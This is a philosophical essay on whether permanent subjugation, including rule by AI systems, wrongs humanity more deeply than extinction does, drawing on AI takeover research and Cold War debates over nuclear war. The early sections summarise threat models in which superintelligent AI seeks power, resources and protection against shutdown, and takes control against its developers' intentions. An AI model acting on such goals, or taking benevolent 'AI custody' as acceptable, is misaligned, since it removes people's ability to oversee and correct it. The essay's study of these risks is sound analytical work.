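# Whether subjugation or extinction more deeply wrongs humanity as a collective

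## The two outcomes and what it means to wrong a group

Human extinction and the permanent subjugation of humanity are two ways a far stronger power could end human control of the future. Extinction means that all human beings die and leave no descendants. Subjugation means that humanity survives under a ruler it did not choose, cannot remove and cannot hold to account. That ruler might be a state with overwhelming weapons, or it might be one or more AI systems, in which case the subjugation is AI custody, whether the rule is harsh or kind.

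Extinction leaves nobody alive. Under subjugation, everyone may live on, raise children and have better medicine than any earlier generation, but the ruler decides whatever it wants and nobody can stop it. Comparing the two outcomes is harder for humanity as a group than for its individual members, for whom survival may seem obviously better. A collective wrong is a wrong to a group as a group, beyond the wrongs to each of its members. Conquerors have inflicted grave collective wrongs on nations even when most of the people survived.

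### Why writers on AI take both outcomes seriously

Much current writing about the two outcomes concerns AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets out the usual reasoning. AI systems that match the best human engineers could help build their own successors, and the process could end in superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, more resources and protection against shutdown, so a superintelligence might seek all three whatever its designers intended. Even without hatred or consciousness, it could kill people simply by using resources they depend on. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which forty per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. A state that reached superintelligence first might also use it to rule the world.

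*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how humanity could lose control slowly. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and buy things, and partly because these institutions run on human labour and thought. If machines take over the labour and thought, the second reason disappears, and humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI staging a coup.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish strictly between extinction and permanent disempowerment. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived, and the survivors might be free to rebuild. Permanent disempowerment could happen to a large, healthy and prosperous population.

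### What people would lose in a takeover

"Disempowerment" covers several losses. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2025), assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems gain great power and care nothing for human flourishing, then distinguishes three things people might suffer.

- *Domination* is illegitimate power over others, where power over someone means the ability to get that person to do what they otherwise would not. Some power over others is harmless. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who directs the players with their consent and for their good.
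- *Incapacitation* is the loss of the capacity to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and some purpose.
- *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss, as a species, of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

One of these losses can occur without the other. In one of Bales's cases, AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy and leave Earth to its inhabitants, who run a flourishing society there but have no say in anything beyond it. Humanity is then disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Rule by a single human dictator would subjugate nearly everyone, but it would not count as disenfranchisement because a human would still be steering civilisation.

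Bales also argues that AI can gain power without leaving people with less. Domination always means power over somebody, but the power to get things done can grow for everyone. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes richer and leaves other people more capable too. So a takeover would ruin human lives only if it led to something further, such as forced labour, the suppression of resistance or the seizure of land and materials. Ruling people by force would also make sense only for an AI in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, strong enough to control humans but weak enough to want their labour or fear their anger.

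Bales considers the case for a radical takeover speculative, sets extinction aside, and mostly declines to judge how bad each loss would be. The distinctions are still useful because they identify the kind of subjugation that is hardest to compare with extinction, in which a ruler dominates and disenfranchises humanity but incapacitates nobody. A ruler who starved and tormented its subjects, by contrast, would give each of them a personal grievance.

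*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that something close to this is the likely result of the present course of AI development. Farmers mistreat animals, and conquerors mistreated populations, as a side effect of extracting something from them. A technologically mature superintelligence would have no such motive, because it would have no use for people. Keeping them alive and well would take a tiny share of its resources, so even a slight regard for human welfare would be enough, and training on human writing might supply that much. The post compares this to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which most people would not let die out if saving it were safe and took few resources. But humanity would lose nearly everything else. Some four billion galaxies lie within reach, and humanity's share would be too small for any human being ever to grow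 into an equal of the minds in charge.

Commenters on the post thought the balance was fragile, because an AI with slightly less regard for people would let them die out and one with slightly more would share real power. One commenter compared humanity's share of sunlight to a few dollars of a billionaire's fortune, which billionaires don't give to strangers either, and pointed to how humans have treated indigenous peoples and other species. Another replied that people do spend some of their resources on endangered species, and that the same fraction of an AI's resources would keep humanity going. The thread also includes a very loose idea of survival, in which an AI might let everyone now living die and later restart humanity from genetic data and cultural records.

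In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AI systems took power against their developers' intentions, there would be about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. Sparing humanity would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI would eventually command. But even if humanity survived, about 35 per cent of people would die on average, some of them because killing helped the takeover succeed. Subjugation might therefore begin with a massacre, so it is a simplification to contrast everyone dying with everyone living on.

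Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, predicts either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, with little in between. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi thinks humans would be unlikely to last long once AIs controlled the future. These predictions are guesses about systems nobody has built yet, and they give no grounds for dismissing either subjugation or extinction.

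### Three questions that are easily confused

There are three separate questions about subjugation and extinction: which is worse overall, which wrongs individuals more, and which wrongs humanity as a group more. How bad an outcome is depends on everything that anyone, including future generations, gains or loses by it. An asteroid could kill everyone without wronging anyone, because a wrong requires someone who can answer for the act and someone with a claim against it. Individuals have claims against being killed, injured, robbed or confined. If a group has claims of its own, they are to things its members hold only together, such as their government.

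Suppose four thousand people live contentedly on an island where their own assembly has made the laws for centuries. A distant state then sends an administrator, who dissolves the assembly and announces that the islanders will never govern themselves again. Nobody is injured or loses land, work, language or faith. The administrator builds a hospital, and within a generation the islanders live five years longer.

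In total, the outcome may well be an improvement. Each islander has a modest complaint, having lost a one-in-four-thousand share in making the island's laws. But together the islanders have lost all their self-government, which is a serious wrong if a group can be wronged.

Suppose instead that pirates land, murder forty people and sail away. The outcome is worse than under the administrator, and the forty are wronged as gravely as anyone can be. But the assembly meets the next day, buries the dead and organises a watch, and the islanders still rule themselves. If a fever had killed the same forty people, as many lives would have been lost, but nobody would have wronged anyone.

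A sceptic can reply that the administrator's wrong to the group is only the sum of four thousand modest complaints. That sum seems to leave out the loss of the power to make the island's laws, which no single islander ever held. But the example relies on a judgement that a reader may not share. It does not prove that groups have claims of their own, and it leaves open whether humanity is the right kind of group to have them.

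In practice, wrongs to a group and wrongs to its members also occur together. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 12* (1984) calls the self-determination of peoples "an essential condition" for the effective guarantee of individual human rights. Without self-determination, the islanders have no way to vote out the next administrator if he closes the hospital.

For humanity, the question about individuals is the easiest of the three, because extinction kills everyone alive while comfortable AI custody kills no one. This leaves open which outcome wrongs the group more.

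### The basic terms

A *people* is a group with a shared life across generations that is able to govern itself. The islanders are a people in this sense, unlike the passengers on a ferry. *Self-determination* is the right of a people to decide its own political status and run its own affairs. Under Article 1 of the UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), "all peoples" have this right, though the Covenant does not define a people. The same article separately forbids depriving a people of its means of subsistence. A foreign ruler who feeds a people well therefore meets this second requirement but may still violate the people's right to self-determination.

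*Domination*, in the sense associated with the political philosopher Philip Pettit, means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, even if the other never uses it. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, repeats Pettit's image of a bridled horse that goes where it likes only because its rider lets it. Bales grants that a takeover would plausibly bring domination in this sense, but focuses on whether AI systems would actively exercise their power. Pettit's broader sense matters more for AI custody because it covers a kind ruler that never interferes. Luck suggests that domination by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad.

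*Genocide* has a legal definition, in Article II of the UN General Assembly's *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948). A person commits it by doing any of five things with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, as such:

- killing members of the group;
- causing them serious bodily or mental harm;
- deliberately inflicting conditions of life calculated to bring about the group's physical destruction;
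- imposing measures intended to prevent births within it;
- forcibly transferring its children to another group.

The island's administrator did none of these.

*Conquest* is seizing territory and rule over its people by force. It was once a lawful way to gain title, but international law now forbids it. *Occupation* is a foreign army's control of territory. Legally, it is temporary and transfers no sovereignty, however long the army stays.

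### Permanence, and the answers on offer

Extinction is permanent, so the fair comparison is with permanent subjugation. If the administrator sails home after ten years, the islanders have still been wronged, but they can recall their assembly, demand redress and shape their own future again. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise count disempowerment as permanent only when people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it, so a finite interruption does not qualify. Failing to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. A *lock-in* is a state of affairs so stable that those who live under it have no realistic way to change it. It is uncertain whether any ruler could achieve one.

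There are three main answers to which wrong goes deeper. The first is that extinction does, because it destroys the group and with it every chance of freedom. The second is that subjugation does, because it keeps the group in existence but denies self-government to every generation to come. The third is that the two outcomes differ less than they seem to, because a people under permanent foreign rule has already ceased to exist as a people, even if all its members are alive.

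People who give these answers disagree on four questions. Is humanity a collective that can be wronged, or only a large number of individuals? Does the law of genocide, conquest and occupation treat the destruction of a people as worse than permanent rule over it? Could a subjugated humanity ever regain self-rule? And may anyone choose between the two outcomes on behalf of everyone else?

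## The case that extinction is the deeper wrong

In the island example, a distant state dissolved the assembly and left almost everything else alone. If it had instead poisoned the wells and killed all four thousand islanders, they would still have lost their self-government, but they would also have lost their lives, their language, their songs and every child they might have had.

### The argument from inclusion

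The argument from inclusion makes the same point about any people:

1. A people has living members, generations to come, a culture, a place in the world alongside other peoples, and self-rule.
2. Extinction takes all of these away.
3. Subjugation takes away self-rule. A harsh ruler may take much more, but a ruler could leave the rest largely as it was.
4. Someone who takes everything that another takes, and further good things besides, takes more.
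5. The more someone takes from a people without right, the more deeply they wrong it.

If all five steps hold, extinction wrongs a people more deeply than subjugation does.

The argument is attractive because it doesn't require deciding how much freedom is worth compared with life. Let *s* be the value of a people's self-rule and *r* the value of everything else it has. A people loses *s* through subjugation and *s* + *r* through extinction. Extinction is therefore the greater loss whenever *r* is above zero, even for someone who values self-rule a thousand times more than everything else combined.

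The arithmetic depends on the rest keeping some value once self-rule has gone. A culture may be worth less to people who practise it only because a ruler lets them. If *r* fell to zero, the two losses would be equal, which is close to the view that a people under permanent rule has already ceased to exist. Subjugation would be the greater loss only if life under the ruler were worse than nothing, as it could be if the ruler tortured everyone for ever. The argument is therefore strongest when the subjugation is mild. Under comfortable AI custody, people would still fall in love, bring up children and play music, and it is hard to see why all of that should count for less than nothing.

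The American journalist Jonathan Schell made a similar argument about nuclear war in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). He thought it a mistake to weigh liberty against the survival of the species, because the species "contains all the benefits of life in the common world". He compared sacrificing the species for one of those benefits to burning down a house in order to redecorate the living room.

Schell also makes the more radical claim that every standard of worth presupposes human beings, so no such standard can measure the worth of humanity itself. Useful things need people to be useful to, for example, and justice needs a society whose members can treat one another justly. If he is right, nobody can add up *s* and *r* for the whole species, and the simple arithmetic fails. Human freedom would still require human beings, so nobody could promote it by killing them all. That is a good reply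 to anyone who proposes to save liberty with a nuclear war, but it doesn't show that unfree existence is better than none, since people could exist forever without being free.

### Losses and wrongs

Critics of the inclusion argument can accept its first four steps but reject the last, arguing that it infers wrongs from losses without justification. The administrator governs islanders who could be governing themselves, and on Pettit's account of domination, that relationship is a wrong in its own right. The relationship requires both parties to exist, so the poisoner, who ends the islanders' self-government by leaving nobody to govern, does not dominate them in this way. Subjugation therefore involves a wrong that extinction lacks, and the two overlap but neither includes the other.

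Murder likewise takes more from a person than captivity does. A man who is shot with forty years left to live loses his liberty for those years along with everything else. If a kidnapper instead locked him in a cellar for those forty years, he would lose less, but he would have to take orders every day.

Defenders of the argument reply that a power able to exterminate a people has that people completely at its mercy, so extermination is also an exercise of domination, even if it is over in a day. They add that courts usually punish murder more severely than kidnapping, although kidnapping can last far longer, which suggests that control over a living victim does not generally outweigh the loss of a life. But this ranking of crimes against individuals may not carry over to a people, which has no single body or lifespan and whose members can live well while it loses its government. The inclusion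 argument does establish that extinction is the larger loss, at least where life under the ruler is worth living. Whether it is also the deeper wrong depends on how much the relationship of ruler to ruled matters by itself.

### The second death and the shared world

Extinction by massacre both kills individuals and ends humankind, and only the second is clearly a loss to humanity as a group. Schell separates these losses by imagining two catastrophes. In one, a nuclear war kills billions of people but leaves a few million alive on a habitable planet, and their descendants may one day restore the population. In the other, a substance escapes into the environment and sterilises everyone without otherwise hurting them. Nobody dies early, but humanity gradually dies out. Schell calls this end of humankind, as distinct from the deaths of all the people in it, a "second death".

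Distinguishing death from the end of births helps separate the collective wrong of extinction from the individual ones. Each death belongs to the person who dies, but Schell writes that birth "is our common possession", since the power to bring new generations into the world belongs to the species and every living person has already benefited from it. Ending all births therefore takes away something that people hold only together.

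Schell takes the idea of a common world from the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who distinguished it from the private realm in *The Human Condition* (1958). The private realm consists of a person's own thoughts, passions and pleasures, and it ends when that person dies. The common world consists of cities, institutions, nations, works of art and bodies of knowledge. It is "what we enter when we are born", and it outlasts us only because it is public, meaning that people can see and hear the same things, talk about them and pass them on. Although the common world survives any one person's death, extinction would end it.

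Arendt also held that whoever destroys a people destroys part of the world that all other peoples share. Each people sees that world from its own position, and nobody else can supply its view once it has gone. If the islanders die, the inhabitants of the next island lose something too. This helps explain why exterminating a people is more than a large number of murders. The argument does not extend neatly to humanity as a whole, because no neighbours would be left to bear the loss. For human extinction, we need Schell's point instead, that the whole common world is destroyed at once, including everyone who might have noticed that a part was missing.

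Subjugation might leave much of that world intact. Schell observes that even the most thorough totalitarian governments never completely shaped their subjects' lives. Alexander Solzhenitsyn grew up in the Soviet Union but drew much of his spiritual sustenance from earlier centuries of Russian life, and many Chinese customs survived a long assault by China's own government. But these rulers were human and had limited means, and Arendt's common world includes institutions and public life as well as books and customs. A humanity that never again decided anything important would keep its libraries but lose a good deal of what Arendt had in mind. Even so, people could still write, argue, remember and have children, which extinction would make impossible.

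### The missing victim

Extinction is hard to call a wrong because, as Schell writes, it "doesn't seem to happen to anybody". The people it kills will not be alive to suffer from the loss of the future, and the people it prevents from being born will never exist to miss their lives. Islanders ruled by a foreign administrator can complain for centuries, whereas nobody is left to complain after the poisoning.

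Part of the answer is that the wrong is done while the victims are still alive. A murder victim is not there afterwards either, yet few people conclude that murder wrongs no one. The victim had a claim against the murderer while alive, and the murderer violated it. When the distant state poisons the wells, four thousand islanders have a claim against it, and so does the island people, if a people can have claims. Extinction then removes any chance of accusation, mourning or redress, which if anything counts against the perpetrator.

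Appealing to timing doesn't solve the problem for future generations, though. They don't exist before or after the poisoning, so they never have a claim that anyone could violate. If the special wrong of extinction is a wrong to them, its victims, unlike murder victims, never exist.

The difficulty is clearer if the killing is taken away. Compare two things that a far stronger power might do:

- It kills every human being tonight.
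- It sterilises every human being tonight, by force and without pain, and then leaves the planet for good.

The massacre takes the rest of every person's life, whereas after the sterilisation everyone lives out a normal span and the last person dies a little over a century later. The sterilised still have serious complaints. Someone has altered their bodies without consent and denied many of them children they wanted. The youngest will grow old with nobody to look after them, and many people may find that teaching, building or research means little when nobody will inherit the results. But because they keep their lives, the massacre is plainly the greater personal wrong for most people.

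Humanity ends whether everyone is massacred or births are prevented until no one is left. If the collective wrong lies in ending the group, it is about equally deep in both cases, and the massacre is worse because of what it does to individuals. The Genocide Convention fits this view, since it covers preventing births as well as killing.

Sterilisation also allows a fairer comparison between extinction and subjugation, because the horror of mass killing no longer affects the answer. Suppose the islanders face either forced sterilisation, followed by a last century of governing themselves, or permanent rule by the administrator, with descendants for as long as the island lasts. Those who think extinction is the deeper wrong must say that sterilisation wrongs the islanders more, even though they would rule themselves to the end. That judgement is defensible, but many people will hold it less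 firmly than the judgement that a massacre is worse than rule by an administrator.

Contractualism, the moral theory of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, gives one explanation of why the judgement weakens. On this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and the grounds for rejecting a principle must belong to some individual. Extinction might be wrong for four obvious reasons: it prevents many people from being born, it ends rational life and civilisation, it brings pain or early death to the living, and it causes them grief and despair. A contractualist who doesn't count objections from merely possible people can accept only the last two, because only those give an actual person grounds to object. The massacre and forced sterilisation are then enormous wrongs. But if everyone freely decided to have no children, nobody would have a complaint, and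 humanity could die out without any wrong being done. On this view, extinction adds no further wrong to those done to the individual victims of a catastrophe.

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He judged the difference between the two wars to be far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because extinction would prevent all the happiness and achievement that the survivors' descendants could have had.

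Parfit's comparison shows how much might be lost, but it does not identify anyone who is wronged. Contractualists can name victims, but they find that those victims have no special complaint about extinction. The case for extinction as the deeper collective wrong needs a victim that exists at the time of the act and has a claim to continue, and humanity itself would fit. Contractualists cannot rule out humanity as a victim without begging the question, because they assume from the start that only individuals have complaints. But Schell's argument does not prove that humanity is such a victim either, and the whole case depends heavily on whether humanity is a collective that can have claims.

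### Duties to earlier generations

Extinction may also wrong past generations. Kaczmarek and Beard (2019), in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong the forebears who sacrificed "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity. On their account, someone who makes a sacrifice for another's good entrusts that person with a duty to make good use of it, and a recipient who squanders the benefit wrongs the giver. Extinction would make a vast number of past sacrifices less worthwhile, and would therefore wrong the people who made them.

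Suppose an earlier generation of islanders drained a marsh so that their descendants could farm it, and many died of fever while digging. If the present islanders let the sea back in out of boredom, they seem to have wronged the diggers. On Kaczmarek and Beard's view, the islanders would also wrong the diggers by choosing to die out.

Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, raises two objections. The first is that it is unclear what counts as realising the benefits of a sacrifice. The diggers may have got what they died for once their grandchildren had eaten from the fields, in which case a much later extinction takes nothing from them. Or the benefits may be realised only if people go on harvesting for as long as the land allows. The argument against extinction needs something like the second reading, but many people who make sacrifices for their children do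 not have that in mind. The second objection is that the argument assumes, without support, that coming into existence benefits people and that this benefit matters morally. Without that assumption, no one loses anything if nobody is born to eat the later harvests.

The argument faces a further problem when an outside power causes the extinction. The duty Kaczmarek and Beard describe falls on those who received the benefit. A conqueror may have received nothing from the islanders' ancestors, and so has no trust of theirs to break. Someone who burns another family's heirlooms wrongs the family, and perhaps the great-grandmother who saved to buy them, but does not betray her as a careless heir would.

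Duties to the past count against both subjugation and extinction. Edmund Burke, whom Schell quotes, called society a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. Schell points out that the heirs whom Burke accused of squandering their inheritance in the French Revolution were at least still alive, whereas a generation can now destroy the heirs as well as the inheritance. Schell also cites Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, which called on the living to devote themselves to the cause for which the soldiers had died. That cause was government by the people, so mere survival under a ruler nobody could remove would fail those soldiers too. Duties to the past count more heavily against extinction only because it would also defeat everyone who worked for something other than political freedom, like the diggers in the marsh.

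Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, is sceptical of duties to the dead and looks instead at the work they left behind. Knutzen starts from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's remark that it would be a shame for humanity's story to stop soon, given how exciting it has been and how many of its long undertakings are incomplete. Knutzen's main example is science. Unlike art, which can continue for ever without getting nearer to any particular goal, science has the goal of understanding nature systematically, and each generation can bring it closer. Like the first runners in a relay race, early scientists share in the result, even though they don't live to see it.

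On this view, extinction is bad partly because it ends humanity's pursuit of achievements such as scientific discovery. Their value doesn't depend on happiness, since discovering how common intelligent life is in the universe would be worthwhile even if it made nobody better off. Their value is also separate from justice. Feeding everyone may be far more urgent than launching another space probe, but justice is a reason to treat people well if they exist and gives no reason for there to be people at all.

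Knutzen adds that none of this requires humanity to be a subject with moral standing of its own. A runner can want the team to win without thinking that the team exists beyond its members. So people who doubt that groups have claims can still accept the argument, but it explains a loss without identifying anyone whom the loss wrongs.

This argument supports ranking extinction as the deeper wrong only if people under the ruler still have real work to do. A superintelligent ruler might quickly finish human science, leaving people to look up the answers. Knutzen accepts that this reason against extinction would lapse if humanity ever completed its valuable projects. Knutzen also suggests that a shorter future in which humanity reaches its full potential could be more meaningful than a long one with little cultural development, even if the shorter one contained less happiness in total. By that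 measure, a million years of comfortable stagnation under a ruler might be only a little better than no future.

### Russell on tyranny and time

The arguments so far compare the two outcomes as finished states, while Bertrand Russell's argument is about what can still happen afterwards. The American revolutionary Patrick Henry is supposed to have demanded liberty or death in 1775, and during the Cold War some people applied the slogan to the whole species, saying they would prefer human extinction to a Communist victory. Russell answers them in a chapter of *Has Man a Future?* (1961) called "Liberty or Death?".

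Russell writes that dying for a cause is noble if the cause is good and the death promotes it. A nuclear war could not promote liberty, because it would either leave nobody alive to be free or, at best, leave survivors under tight despotisms that rationed every necessity.

Russell then argues that even if Communism is as bad as its fiercest enemies believe, later generations could still improve it. He suggests that people in time "reformed or swept away" every one of history's many dreadful tyrannies. The same reasoning applies to a Communist who would rather see humanity die than live under capitalism, since neither system "can be built upon a world of corpses". Russell adds that whatever right a country has to defend its own form of government, it has no right to exterminate people in India and Africa who want no part in the quarrel.

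*Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s* describes Russell as a long-standing critic of Soviet rule who had written anti-Communist booklets for a series that the British Foreign Office subsidised. It also traces his growing hope for a more liberal Russia, which he first called possible but "very far from certain" in an essay against Communism. When he revised the essay for a later book, he wrote that there were signs of such a change. He had therefore considered that the regime might not soften, and the 1961 argument does not depend on its softening soon.

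Later events support the argument. Russell's chapter mentions dictatorships in Portugal and Spain as well as the Soviet Union. Portugal's fell in 1974, Spain held free elections in 1977, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Anyone who had chosen extinction in 1961 to escape Soviet rule would have given up the whole human future to avoid a regime that lasted only thirty more years.

Karl Jaspers argued in *The Future of Mankind* (1958) that a free life is more than mere life, and that people may risk even the life of all humanity for its sake. Schell replies that this stretches a rule for individuals too far. Socrates died out of duty to his conscience and to Athens, and Athens survived to benefit. A person can die for others, but humanity as a whole has no others to die for. Those who would risk everyone's life are also risking lives that are not their own, including those of people not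 yet born.

Like Russell, Schell argues that any political system can change and decline, but "extinction is eternal". He also worries that governments could use the goal of preventing extinction to justify every kind of repression. In the 1970s, the Soviet authorities were already denouncing their critics as wreckers of détente. Schell calls this danger much smaller than extinction, but he refuses to excuse crimes committed in the name of survival.

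Russell's argument is weaker when applied to permanent subjugation. If a regime has even a one per cent chance of ending in any given century, and that chance never shrinks, it has about a 63 per cent chance of ending within ten thousand years, so humanity could outlast a very durable tyrant. But the tyrants Russell had in mind grew old, quarrelled with their successors and needed their subjects' labour, and an AI ruler might do none of these things. The American philosopher Sidney Hook also objected that tyrannies fall partly because some people are prepared to risk death resisting them.

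Anyone choosing between the two outcomes would know that extinction is permanent but couldn't be sure that subjugation would be. That is a strong reason to fear extinction more. But if subjugation really were permanent, Russell's history of fallen tyrannies would have no bearing on which outcome wronged humanity more.

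## The case that permanent subjugation is at least as deep a wrong

Russell expected tyrannies to fall eventually. Three years earlier, in *The Future of Mankind*, Karl Jaspers had treated total rule as the only threat to humanity equal to the atomic bomb. He thought that people may risk even the life of all humanity for freedom. *Books* (1961), TIME's review of the English translation, quotes his reason for ranking the two dangers equally: "By one, we lose life; by the other, a life that is worth living."

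### Jaspers on total rule

The passages that Bousquet (2024), in *Nuclear existentialism*, collects from the book form an argument in five steps:

1. Human beings are free by nature and are most fully human when they aim at more than survival. Jaspers calls sacrifice "the foundation of true humanity".
2. Total rule destroys freedom altogether.
3. What remains under total rule is therefore biological survival, which is not a truly human life.
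4. People may stake life for the sake of a life worth living. Jaspers explicitly includes "individual life as well as all life".
5. Accepting total rule is therefore too high a price for removing the danger of nuclear war.

The third step is the most important, and it applies only to total rule, which is narrower than rule without consent. Jaspers used the term for a system of terror that wipes out all freedom and dignity, as in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, and not for every dictatorship. He drew on Hannah Arendt's analysis of both regimes. He had also lived under the Nazis, who were about to send him and his wife to a concentration camp in 1945 when American troops captured Heidelberg.

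A kind ruler does not fit this description. Jaspers writes that life under complete total rule would be "an artificial horror", unlike the life of animals amid natural plenty. Comfortable AI custody would be much closer to that life of plenty. People could still choose their friends, work and religion, which the regimes Jaspers had in mind tried to control. His argument applies here only if a life without any say in humanity's future fails to be truly human, however free it is in other ways. Many people who have never had much political influence would probably reject that view of their own lives.

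Jaspers also wrote of staking life rather than throwing it away. As TIME's reviewer explains, Jaspers thought neither disaster was certain to be final. One atomic bomb might not lead to the use of all the others, and humanity, if blackmailed into slavery, might eventually escape. So he defends risking extinction to avoid a risk of slavery. He does not say what to think if both were certain and permanent, although his premises suggest he would consider them about equally bad.

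Bouvier (2024), in *Peur de la bombe atomique ou peur des Enfers*, finds the book politically one-sided because Jaspers could accept the bomb in American hands but thought it monstrous in Communist ones. That is a reason to distrust Jaspers's judgement of the Cold War, but the five steps would apply equally to a tyranny from any side.

### Whether no world could be better than some worlds

In *The Question of the Bomb*, the American editor Irving Kristol (1958) put the issue more bluntly, complaining that British campaigners against nuclear weapons never said whether "no world should be preferable to some worlds". He thought the bomb had raised no new moral question. Everyone now had to ask whether anything in life is worth more than life itself, but some peoples had faced that question before. Victorious Greek cities often slaughtered the men of a defeated city and enslaved the women and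 children. Medieval Jews in Christian lands, and Christians in Muslim lands, sometimes had to choose between forced conversion and annihilation.

Subjugation would be worse than extinction if it meant endless torture for everyone, but it doesn't follow that a mild tyranny would be worse, or even nearly as bad.

C. C. Wrigley (1958), a reader of the magazine, replied that the answer was no, arguing, much as Schell later did, that liberty and all other values require people. But evils require people too, and an empty world contains neither liberty nor slavery, so this argument cannot show that slavery is better than emptiness.

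Wrigley also thought it monstrous to abandon a human enterprise of a million years over "a relatively ephemeral political quarrel". *The Quick and the Dead*, a May 1958 editorial in Worldview, answers Kristol similarly, arguing that in five hundred or a thousand years nobody will much care whether the Americans or the Russians won, provided somebody is still there. It describes the campaigners as willing to risk "temporary dominance" by the Soviet Union. Both replies therefore assume the tyranny would end. If the winner ruled for ever, people a thousand years later would have good reason to care who had won.

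L. John Collins, a leader of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, objected that Kristol had confused dying for a value with killing for it. Collins (1958) thought he had no right to choose nuclear war on behalf of other people, including those not yet born. The philosopher Günther Anders condemned Jaspers on similar grounds and, as Bousquet records, called the sacrifice of millions murder. These objections to inflicting extinction to prevent tyranny leave open how deep a wrong the tyranny would be, since a wrong can be very deep even if some ways of preventing it are impermissible.

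Kristol did not believe Europe faced a choice between servitude and catastrophe, because the Americans and the Russians were willing to risk destroying the world whatever Europeans thought. He wanted Western Europe to raise large conventional armies so that a crisis need not turn nuclear, but he doubted its people would give up enough televisions, cigarettes and washing machines to pay for them.

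In *The Cold War and the West*, a 1962 symposium in *Partisan Review*, Sidney Hook attacks the idea of survival at any moral cost. He also answers people who think that "right" and "wrong" lose their meaning if no one will survive. On that view, he says, the passengers of a sinking ship could behave as brutally as they liked once they knew everyone would drown. Hook then imagines those who died fighting Hitler asking anyone ready to surrender to the Soviet Union why they had been expected to die resisting evils that others find tolerable to live under.

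Hook is right about the ship, but his point also supports the other side. If moral judgements don't depend on survivors, exterminating humanity is wrong even though nobody will be left to condemn it. His phrase "moral cost" also concerns what people do to stay alive, such as betraying their friends or serving in the tyrant's police. The islanders could live under the administrator without doing anything shameful. Hook gives a good reason not to commit crimes to survive, but much less reason to think that ruling a people who did nothing wrong would wrong them as deeply as killing them. He also did not see himself as choosing extinction, because he thought it dogmatic to predict that a nuclear war would end all life.

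### Sacrifice with nobody left to remember it

Jaspers and Hook both appeal to the honour of dying rather than submitting. Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of international relations, argued in his essay "Death in the Nuclear Age" that extinction would destroy the meaning of such a death. He admired Jaspers, and a few months earlier had called *The Future of Mankind* "a work of major importance" in a review that Bousquet quotes.

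Arms Control Wonk's *From Here to Eternity* (2018) reproduces several passages from the essay, in which Morgenthau ties the meaning of a sacrifice to choice and memory. Leonidas at Thermopylae and Socrates with his hemlock each accepted death for a cause, whereas most victims of a nuclear war would have made no such choice. For a sacrifice to have meaning, other people must also survive to remember the dead. In the *Iliad*, Achilles avenges Patroclus, and Priam mourns his son Hector. Morgenthau writes that if a single blow had killed Patroclus, Hector and everyone who could remember them, the two would have died "not like men but like beasts".

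The sociologist Dennis Wrong (1962) reached a similar conclusion in his contribution to *The Cold War and the West*. He argues that a people's willingness to fight to the death for its civilisation once counted in that civilisation's favour, but that this judgement loses its meaning if there may be no survivors. He calls the slogan "better to die on one's feet than to live on one's knees" terrifyingly inappropriate to nuclear war. Earlier communities that fought without hope could at least answer cruelty with bravery, but people have no opportunity to do so when a machine obliterates millions of them in a few seconds.

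A strong reply to Kristol's historical examples is that human extinction would leave nobody to remember the dead. When medieval Jewish communities died rather than convert, other communities survived, recorded the names of the dead and read them aloud for generations.

Morgenthau's reply shows that humanity could not give meaning to its own extinction by calling it a sacrifice. This has less bearing on the two wrongs themselves, because the depth of a wrong does not depend on whether its victims have a noble way to resist it. A prisoner chained to a wall cannot do anything heroic, but that does not lessen the wrong his captor does him.

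The Cold War writers mostly asked how much people should risk to avoid tyranny. They said less about why ruling a people wrongs it, or whether mild rule would wrong it too. Colonialism is a better test of those questions, but Jaspers dealt with it seriously only in his later work. *In the Shadow of Modern Colonialism* (Schelkshorn, 2026) points out that Jaspers, in his 1949 book on world history, foresaw a struggle between a world empire and a free world order but did not mention British colonial rule.

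### The kind-ruler test

Colonial rulers massacred people, stole land and let millions starve, so it is easy to explain why colonialism was wrong, but harder to explain what would have been wrong with it without these harms. The island's administrator does none of these things. Suppose he also protects the islanders' language and religion and never insults anyone.

In *National Self-Determination* (1990), Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz discuss what they call encompassing groups, whose shared culture shapes much of their members' lives and identities. People depend on such groups for many of the choices that make a life worthwhile, and their self-respect suffers when others despise the group. Self-government is valuable largely as a means of helping the group prosper and protecting its dignity.

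The kind administrator already provides most of what self-government is supposed to secure. Margalit and Raz could reply that a group usually understands its own needs better than outsiders do. Colonial officials who claimed to know better were often badly mistaken. But this reply would fail if a superintelligent ruler really did know better. The islanders' dignity gives them a stronger complaint, because being treated as permanently unfit to govern may be humiliating even if the administrator is always polite. On this view some wrong may remain, but it is probably much smaller than the wrong of destroying the group.

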